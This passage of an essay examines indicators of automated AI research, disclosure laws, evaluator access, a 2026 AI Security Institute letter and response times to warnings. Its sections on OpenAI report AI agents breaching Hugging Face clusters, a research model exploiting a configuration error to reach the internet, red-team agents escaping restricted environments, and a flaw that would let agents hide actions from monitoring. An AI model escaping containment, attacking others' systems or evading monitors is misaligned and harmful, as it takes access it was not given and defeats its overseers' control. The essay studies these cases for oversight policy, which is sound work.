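Records of researchers' time come closest to measuring what the bottleneck formula needs, which is the share of the original labour that people still supply. If a typical experiment took 40 hours of people's time in 2024 and takes 10 now, that share is a quarter, and research can go at most four times as fast. If the time falls to 4 hours, the limit rises to ten times, and the records would show this before any new model did. The comparison works only while the experiments stay similar. It also requires software that tracks what researchers do all day, which they may resent.

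Spending on computing power is easier to report but harder to interpret. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay, excluding shares, according to Inc. Russia's account of the AISI letter. The calculation uses the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. If running the agents costs OpenAI half that, it spends about the same on agents as on researchers. The reported ratio would also double if OpenAI doubled its prices, even if nothing changed in the laboratory.

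The number of researchers a company employs will probably be a late indicator of full automation. Until the last essential tasks are automated, better AI can make each researcher more valuable, so a company may keep hiring while AI takes over most of the work. A fall in staff numbers would therefore be strong evidence of full automation, but a rise is only weak evidence against it.

Comparing AI alone with people who use AI comes closest to Cotra's test without requiring anyone to be fired. Suppose mixed teams complete 40 research projects in a month and AI systems working alone complete 30 equally good ones. Without the people, output falls by 25%, which for those projects is exactly her threshold for full automation. Such experiments are expensive because they need skilled researchers as participants, and the result depends on who takes part. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest using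 tasks that already have a human comparison, which would cost little extra but would leave out the mixed teams.

One abrupt route to full automation is for managers to let AI systems act without review. A list of permitted actions would record that decision on the day it took effect, while most other indicators would show only its results.

The remaining four indicators concern control over the research. Companies would test whether their monitoring catches an AI system they have told to sabotage an experiment, and whether models misbehave in tests without being told to. They would also count defects in AI-produced work and real attempts by AI systems to subvert research. These counts can rise because a company has got better at finding problems, so a government that punished high counts would give companies a reason to look less hard. Test results are less informative if models can recognise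 a test.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues accept that some of these numbers are commercially sensitive and suggest that governments collect them confidentially, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. An average could hide the company that matters most. If three equally large laboratories spend 10% of their computing power on AI researchers and a fourth spends 70%, the industry figure is 25%. A regulator would also need at least the highest value.

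### What companies have to disclose

The law requires developers to report almost none of these indicators. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, comes closest to covering research inside the laboratory. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

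The summary covers risk, and the law does not specify any measure of automation. A company whose AI systems went from leading a quarter of its research to leading half could leave that out if it thought the danger had not changed. The state does not have to publish the summaries, so only officials may see any warning they contain. A model that researchers start using the day after one summary may not appear until the next, three months later.

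New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. In the European Union, duties for the makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, send regulators a report on a model's risks before putting it on the European market, so regulators may never receive a report on a model that stays in the laboratory.

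Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that the existing reporting rules either cover AI research inside companies inadequately or do not specify what to report. Voluntary reporting has not filled the gap. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues looked at the industry from the leading laboratories to the hardware vendors and found no systematic reporting on the share of research automated, the computing power used for AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas AI produced.

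The last of these would be the best indicator of how close full automation is, but it concerns hard tasks, and Toner and colleagues expected data on those to come late. Companies may also struggle to measure it, because an advance usually combines a person's hunch with an AI system's variations on it, and someone has to decide who gets the credit.

Chan, Winter and colleagues propose that governments require companies to send standardised reports to them and to independent auditors. Some of the data would help predict whether an intelligence explosion is possible, such as how a company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Economists could use those figures to estimate returns to research effort, instead of guessing from published papers and press reports. Other data would show whether an explosion had begun, including AI's share of research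 contributions and the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Companies would also have to report how they decide to give AI systems a larger internal role, how they oversee those systems, and what goes wrong.

At least some individuals in the industry support the proposal. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. A reporting rule would also suit a careful company, because its competitors would have to disclose the same information.

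Securities law has already produced a disclosure. In an amended filing before its planned public share sale, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, which is the doubling threshold described earlier. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional post by Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, quotes the passage. The notice came before Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed. But companies have legal reasons to list anything that might go wrong in such a filing, so "may imminently" could mean that Anthropic expects to cross the threshold within weeks or only that its lawyers would not rule it out.

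### Getting someone inside

Outside testers need access to a company's models, and the company can refuse it. In LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, a government spokesperson said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. The same article cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test either company's new models, the second such refusal by Anthropic within a month. A government that depends on companies' goodwill can therefore lose access to the newest models at any time, including when they are improving fastest.

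The most important AI laboratories are in the United States, but its government spends much less than the UK's on examining them. The US counterpart to AISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed another arrangement that September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them. He committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI has since announced that it will allow evaluators in, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, cautiously describes as "at least some form" of embedding. The evaluators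 could see models before release and check a company's figures against its records, which would remove much of the first delay. They could still publish only what the company allowed, unless the agreement said otherwise.

Anthropic gave METR's staff extensive access to study its research, and they found that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. No outsider could have established this from released models alone. But Anthropic then removed so much data from the public version of the study that some critics said the result lacked empirical rigour, as Ball recounts.

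The critics also objected that Anthropic's spending on computing power had been growing even faster than its models' abilities, so that spending might explain the improvement. More openness alone would not settle this objection. The doubled pace is also a late signal. The comparison period ended in October 2025, so the faster pace could have begun up to a year before it was measured.

OpenAI has suggested a measure of progress that outsiders can follow without help from anyone inside the company. Mowshowitz reports that it published the *perplexity* of its base models over time. A base model is a language model before the later training that turns it into an assistant. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words or word fragments.

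A continuous series of perplexity scores on the same text would avoid the problem of models maxing out benchmarks. But outsiders would have to know that the text stayed out of the training data, and perplexity also falls when a company simply trains a larger model. The scores would also leave out later training, which has produced much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. They would probably be a weaker warning of automation than a record of how researchers spend their time, which OpenAI could also publish.

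### The letter to the Prime Minister

In the first prominent case of a government's own experts warning it about automated AI research, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on behalf of AISI, which they direct. The letter is dated 29 November 2026, and the government published it the next day at Burnham's request.

According to Inc. Russia, AISI warned that using AI to develop its successors could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. AISI also saw no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. It did not predict full automation by a given date.

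AISI's main conclusion was that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute said it believed this but remained "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes this statement, which Burnham read to a parliamentary committee. AISI didn't know when progress would accelerate or by how much. Progress could be slowed by shortages of computing power or new training data, or by AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results.

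The letter treats partial automation as dangerous in itself. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking, and any error they miss could affect the next generation of models. This could happen well before AI research is fully automated, so a government that prepares only for what comes after full automation could miss it.

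Most of the evidence on AI research came from the companies. AISI cited Anthropic's 26% figure for August. It also cited an OpenAI figure of almost six eight-hour days of agent work per researcher each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. OpenAI had reported 3.1 in mid-August, so if the two figures count the same thing, the amount nearly doubled within months. The letter acknowledged that many of its statistics relied on developers' own assessments.

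AISI's own measurements cover cybersecurity, a related skill. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI had found the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. The strongest models since then have improved even faster. These results make rapid progress in general more credible, but they provide little evidence about research judgement. The independent evidence is therefore weakest on the tasks that will determine when automation is complete.

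The figures were also old by the time they reached the Prime Minister. Anthropic measured the 26% in August and published it in mid-September, and it appeared in a letter to Burnham at the end of November. That is quick for government, but by then Claude's share would have been just under 40% on the straight line drawn earlier through Anthropic's two values, and about two-thirds on the S-curve. AISI had no independent way to tell which estimate was more accurate, at least none that the press accounts of the letter mention.

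It plans to publish voluntary draft standards on monitoring, on transparency about automated research and on managing the risks. Meanwhile, a UK parliamentary committee had written to the government about the Hugging Face incident, asking what companies must report and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

### Whether a warning has to sound like one

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for AGI* (2017) that people might never agree on when to react to advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) He cited a 1960s psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of the students who sat alone reported the smoke. Only one in ten reported it when seated with two people who were working with the experimenters and ignored it.

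Yudkowsky thought the students could all see the smoke, but each took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave the building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no such signal for AGI. After each new result, a respectable expert could still say that AGI was decades away, and people would keep taking their cues from one another.

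Partial automation seems to fit this description well, because it has no obvious starting point. Ball points out that AI researchers have long used AI to improve AI. He calls it weak recursion when a technology is an important input to its own production, and reserves his alarm for AI controlling the development of its successors with little or no human oversight. If he is right that the two are different in kind, much of the progression to full automation looks ordinary at every step.

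Some AI companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution AI makes to better models, and others use it only for fully autonomous improvement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). When a company announces that recursive self-improvement has begun, outsiders therefore can't tell from the term alone whether it means AI contributions, which began years ago, or fully autonomous improvement, which has not happened yet.

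Still, people did notice in 2026. A national newspaper explained Anthropic's 26% to general readers within days. In Britain, members of parliament questioned Prime Minister Burnham about AI risk in September, after two Anthropic researchers warned publicly that the technology could kill everyone. By December he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, as set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He called for developers to be open about what they know and for independent experts to check their work. Officials who want to act can also point to a published letter from a government's own institute, so such a letter does some of what Yudkowsky thought only an alarm could do.

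This is evidence against the strongest version of his argument, in which nobody in authority reacts until it is too late. It is less clear how much of the reaction was due to the research figures. The week before, a cyberattack had forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham told the committee that the attackers had used AI. Voters can see when a benefits office stops working. If governments respond mainly to visible harm, they will pay much less attention to automation that advances smoothly inside laboratories than to automation that causes accidents along the way.

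People who see the evidence also disagree about what it means. Some prominent people in AI safety said METR's finding of a doubled pace made them feel physically ill, while researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who saw the same figures in the same week, doubted that it showed much. President Trump, whose government has far more power over the leading laboratories than Burnham's, had dismissed the case for guardrails in September, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

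## How much time each kind of response needs

A decision maker who believes the evidence still needs time to act on it. A laboratory can stop a training run within hours. A legislature usually takes months or years, and an inspectorate can't start until it has staff, access and working equipment. Nobody knows how long the ramp from partial to full automation will be, but some response times are on record. In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped work on its most capable models, and public dates show how long most of the steps took.

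### From escape to restart at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face on 11 July and had administrator access to several of its computing clusters in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face caught the intruder and announced this on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, unaware that its own agents were involved. On 19 July OpenAI started investigating a break-in on its own systems, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and keys. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the ten days from the start of the hack.

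Once OpenAI knew, it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then decided job by job what could safely resume. It also halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August.

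The September case was shorter. Around 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| Interval | July and August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Escape to OpenAI's recognition of it | 9 days | About a day, or less |
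| Recognition to restart of the last major training run | 39 days | 11 days |
| Restart to public announcement of it | 4 days | 22 days |

Stopping was the easy part in both cases. In July, most of the delay before OpenAI acted came from not knowing about the problem, and most of the time afterwards went on engineering, such as stronger isolation between jobs and wider monitoring. The second restart was probably quicker because much of that work was already in place. OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI then closed them. AI can therefore help a laboratory respond faster to problems that AI causes.

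A fast restart doesn't prove that the repair worked. The September escape came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new requirements. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

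These cases also favoured a quick response, because a break-in has a victim who notices it, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. When the share of a laboratory's research done by AI rises from 50% to 70%, no systems go down and no other company gets in touch to ask what happened. I expect the laboratory to take longer to recognise that kind of change, and longer still to agree that it calls for a pause.

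### What a pause by one company buys

A company that pauses gets time to repair its own safeguards. How much time everybody else gets depends on how far ahead it is. If its competitors carry on at their usual pace:

*delay to the most advanced AI anywhere = length of the pause, or the company's lead if that is shorter*

If the leading laboratory is two months ahead and pauses for 39 days, the most advanced AI arrives 39 days later than it would have. If the lead is only two weeks, the same pause delays the most advanced AI by two weeks, and another laboratory leads for the rest of the pause. A pause by a company in third place doesn't delay the most advanced AI at all.

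A pause of the same length puts a company further behind its competitors when research is moving faster. At five times today's pace, a competitor makes about seven months' worth of today's progress in six weeks. So a company will find it hardest to pause when research is fastest, which is also the stage of the ramp when a pause would matter most.

Anthropic also says it delayed the first stage of training new frontier models by six weeks, and that it decided this independently of any safety incident (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). If all the leading companies delayed by six weeks at once, the frontier would move back six weeks whatever their leads over one another, but nobody has arranged this so far. In September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with competitors, though agreement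 might be hard to reach (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). At the end of November, OpenAI was still asking for common standards, and complained that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage without its knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards.

The effect of a pause depends on what the company stops. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training in August, and halting reinforcement learning does not by itself keep researchers from using existing models. The September pause also covered internal use of the frontier models, which is closer to what a response to automated research would need, because models speed up research when researchers use them.

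### Laws and summits

Legislators have recently acted fairly quickly on AI. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year after signature, and the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year after the act entered into force in August 2024.

Those intervals leave out the time before a law passes, which is often longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for general-purpose models applied 52 months later. Legislators added those duties after the first draft, as the technology changed. All three laws deal mostly with disclosure and risk management. A law that could make a company slow its own research would meet far more resistance.

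Governments can act much faster with powers they already have. Tom's Hardware mentions that US export controls kept Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June 2026, until the company restored it with a filter against one technique for finding security flaws. But blocking customers' access to a model may not stop the company's own researchers from using it, so this power is a poor fit for automated research.

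International agreement is slower. On 22 September 2026, Prime Minister Burnham said he would put AI at the centre of Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. He pointed to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups drew up principles for each country to implement, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). He wants the leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit, scheduled for 27–28 November 2027 according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

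The compact would have four guardrails. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check them, and AI must serve the public and be kept from bad actors. 10 Downing Street says the AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, so that governments can start discussing them.

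The summit is 14 months after its announcement, and countries would still need time to put an agreement into effect after signing it. If they took as long as California did with its law, the first national rules would apply around the end of February 2028. At New York's pace, they would apply near the end of that year. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. The Straits Times reports that Burnham himself acknowledged the world couldn't wait for the summit before acting. The United States may not sign, because President Trump opposes guardrails.

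Burnham did announce some quicker steps. For example, his government will amend a cybersecurity bill after the attack on its pensions department. The amendment only commits ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services, and a government can promise a review within a week.

### What inspectors need before they can inspect

If governments agreed that no company may let AI systems run more than a certain share of its research without human approval, someone would have to check that companies complied. This would require inspectors who understand AI research, a legal right to enter laboratories and data centres, equipment that both sides trust, and a standard way to measure the share of research that AI systems run.

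Companies and evaluators have begun to arrange access for evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge to let evaluators work inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months, so its assessment should finish around March 2027. It will study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

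That makes about six months from promise to findings, with a company that volunteered and existing evaluators. The evaluators can see unreleased models, source code and training data. But OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave confidential evidence out of its reports, and Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. An inspector sent by a foreign government would want stronger rights, and the company's own government would be much less willing to grant them.

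Deciding what to measure may be the hardest part. OpenAI's leaders propose combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other evaluations. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes the company describing perplexity as the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI publishes, because it calculates them with internal code.

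Inspectors might find computing power easier to count, because chips are physical objects in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. But the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run AI systems that do research in the afternoon, and an inspector would need to tell these uses apart without seeing the company's secrets. Chan and colleagues list tools for verifying such agreements among the things governments should prepare, and they recommend funding research into the methods, which suggests that much remains to be built.

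Arms control agreements can take much longer to negotiate than to put into effect. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in November 1981 and signed the INF Treaty more than six years later, in December 1987, after a break of more than a year in the talks. The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988 and inspectors started work that July, less than seven months after the signing. Missiles are also much easier to inspect than a research programme, since both sides knew what the missiles looked like and roughly where to find them.

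An agreement on AI research might have the opposite problem, with the diplomats ready before the equipment is. For example, negotiators might need 12 months to settle the rules, engineers 18 months to build and test the monitoring equipment, and inspectors another six months to install it and learn to use it. The process would take three years if each group waited for the one before, but only two if the engineers started at the same time as the negotiators. These numbers are invented, and 12 months for negotiation is probably optimistic, judging by the INF talks, but starting the technical work early would save time under any plausible numbers.

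### A budget for warning time

Since the delay in seeing and believing the signal comes off the ramp, a measure is too late if:

*length of the ramp < delay + response time*

In 2023, Davidson gave a 30% chance that the ramp from AI doing 20% of AI research tasks to doing all of them would last less than three years. On that estimate, a measure that takes three years, such as the imagined inspection scheme, has roughly a 30% chance of coming too late, even if governments start work the day AI passes 20%. If they start a year later, the ramp has to last four years for the measure to be ready in time. Davidson gave no figure for four years, but interpolating between his figures for three and ten years puts the chance of being too late at roughly 36% to 40%, depending on the method used.

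| Response time | Chance of being late, no delay | Chance of being late, one year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Under 10% | About 13% |
| 1 year | 10% | 20% |
| 2 years | 20% | 30% |
| 3 years | 30% | 36–40% |

Delay raises the risk proportionally more for quicker responses. A one-year delay doubles the risk for a response that takes one year, but raises it by only about a quarter for one that takes three years.

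Some of the ramp has probably passed already. If Kwa's estimate is right, AI research had reached the 20% mark by January 2026, so at least eleven months of the ramp had passed by December. A three-year measure started in December still has about the same chance as before of finishing before full automation, roughly 30%. Full automation did not arrive in those eleven months, which rules out the shortest ramps and offsets the lost time. This estimate depends on Davidson's probabilities, and a forecaster who has watched the last three years might well choose shorter ramps.

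Once we know the length of the ramp from partial to full automation, we can ask how long each response can be delayed. The table uses the response times from this year's cases and the recent laws.

| Response | Months needed | Longest delay, three-year ramp | Longest delay, one-year ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer overhaul, from recognition to restart | 1.3 | 35 months | 11 months |
| California's law, from signature to effect | 3 | 33 months | 9 months |
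| Outside evaluators, from pledge to findings | 6 | 30 months | 6 months |
| New York's law, from signature to effect | 12 | 24 months | None |
| Manchester Compact, from announcement to summit | 14 | 22 months | 2 months too late |
| The compact, then a law at New York's pace | 26 | 10 months | 14 months too late |
| EU rules, from first proposal to effect | 52 | 16 months too late | 40 months too late |

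In a three-year ramp, most of these responses can succeed if governments don't waste the first year. In a one-year ramp, a year of delay would make even OpenAI's overhaul too late. Anthropic's figure for August took about three months to reach the prime minister. The same delay would leave nine months of a one-year ramp, enough time for outside evaluators but not for a law that took as long as New York's.

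A measure can still be useful if it takes effect after full automation. A reporting law that comes a month late, for example, still gives governments information they would otherwise lack. But rules that depend on human researchers to notice problems, or to refuse to do something, become much less effective once the laboratory no longer needs those researchers.

Better AI may shorten some responses, as it did when OpenAI's agents searched for flaws in the company's defences. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence in computer security to speed up together for this reason. They contrast this with biology, where AI might help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to everybody one at a time. Legislation is more like the vaccine, because an AI system can draft a bill in minutes but a parliament still has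 to agree to it.

### Does a warning slow anyone down?

The budget assumes that people use the time to prepare. They may do something else with it.

Some evidence suggests that warnings prompt preparation. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI spent weeks strengthening its research environments, at what it called great cost to its research. Burnham set out his plans for the compact in the same parliamentary appearance in which he quoted the AI Security Institute's warning. Both responses probably happened sooner because of a warning, although both also followed security incidents.

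The same evidence could make competitors hurry. A report that one laboratory has doubled the pace of its research gives regulators reason to prepare, but it also shows other laboratories that automation works and how far behind they are. Governments might react more sharply. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could lead rivals to threaten or take pre-emptive action. The Associated Press notes that Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top national and economic security priority. A president with that priority may see signs of acceleration as a reason to remove obstacles.

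How much a warning speeds up its readers' AI research depends on how hard they were already working on it. The leading companies are all trying to automate their own research, so they would learn little from a rival's announcement that the goal is worth pursuing. Details of how the rival did it would help them much more, but a warning doesn't need to include those. A government that had paid little attention to AI, however, could respond to a warning by joining the race. Publishing the share of work automated therefore seems less dangerous among companies than among states.

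It is hard to tell in 2026 which effect is stronger. Companies announce their pauses but have no reason to announce that a competitor's progress made them skip a test, so the public record will make them look more cautious than they were.

Confidential reporting would avoid some of this, since a regulator could learn that automation was advancing quickly without telling every competitor. It would not reassure a foreign government that suspected the worst. To address that, Chan and colleagues suggest that countries share incident reports, agree to tell one another about early-warning signs, and make clear whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated research. They also recommend war games, so that officials can learn how they would be tempted to act before they face the situation for real.

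Governments can also respond to false alarms. At first, a temporary speedup in research or one company catching up with its rivals looks much like the start of explosive progress. Suppose a rule stopped the largest training runs for 11 days, the length of OpenAI's September pause, each time an indicator crossed a threshold. Four false alarms a year would stop those runs for 44 days, or 12% of the year. After the third, a company subject to the rule would reasonably argue for a higher threshold. If the government agreed, the next alarm would come later in the ramp-up.

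A missed alarm can do far more harm than a 44-day delay, which is a good reason to accept quite a few false alarms. But people see the delays a precaution causes without seeing the disasters it prevented.

### Deciding before the signal comes

A government or company needs less warning time if it does the slow work in advance. It can decide what it will do, obtain the powers and equipment, and choose the signal that will trigger the measure. Then only carrying out the measure has to fit into the warning time.

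Suppose the three-year measure takes 33 months to prepare and three months to put into force. If the preparation is already complete when AI research reaches the 20% mark, the chance of being late falls from 30% to under 10%. If it takes a year to believe the signal, the chance falls from 36–40% to about 13%. Preparing in advance reduces the chance of being late far more than believing the signal sooner would, because the preparation takes longer than the delay.

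OpenAI's new monitoring system is a small working example. It checks models in training and testing, and raises its most urgent alert when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, even if nobody has proved that the danger is real. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

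OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). When OpenAI found in August that Astra might be at that level in cybersecurity, it tightened its controls without waiting to confirm it. The two-week training pause and this finding came so close together, and so soon after the Hugging Face attack, that it is hard to tell which signal prompted OpenAI's response. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack specifically.

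OpenAI now wants something similar for the whole industry. In a blog post of 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that every developer should show it has adequate safeguards before its models pass each agreed level of capability. The first level would concern whether people can still reliably monitor what a model does. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited what it lost by pausing in September as a reason for common rules, which would let a careful company avoid falling behind. If competitors followed such rules, a company's lead would no longer limit the value of its pause.

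Chan and colleagues suggest measures that governments could prepare in the same way. They could limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period, require certain automated research to run on networks cut off from the internet, or work out with data-centre operators how to halt particular research jobs. A procedure for halting jobs would be especially useful in a short ramp. Officials could rehearse it with a harmless job and learn how many hours the halt takes.

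The main drawback of deciding early is having to choose the signal before knowing what automation will look like. A rule tied to the speed of research might not trigger before full automation, and one tied to the share of work automated could trigger because staff had reclassified some tasks. A company that knows the threshold may also keep its official figure just below it. Using several indicators would make such mistakes less likely, but requiring more of them to agree would delay the warning.

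The promise also has to hold when the signal arrives. On the day OpenAI announced its August pause, it also said it would revise the framework behind the pause (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI presented the changes as tightening its rules, but a company that can rewrite its own rules in a crisis can also loosen them, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A law would bind companies more firmly, but it would also be harder to correct if it turned out to be wrong.

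A power to slow AI research is also open to abuse. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that uses a badly designed rule to hold back every company except a favoured one. To prevent that, a law could fix the signal and the response in advance and leave officials little choice over whom to stop, but a mistaken threshold would then do more harm. OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.
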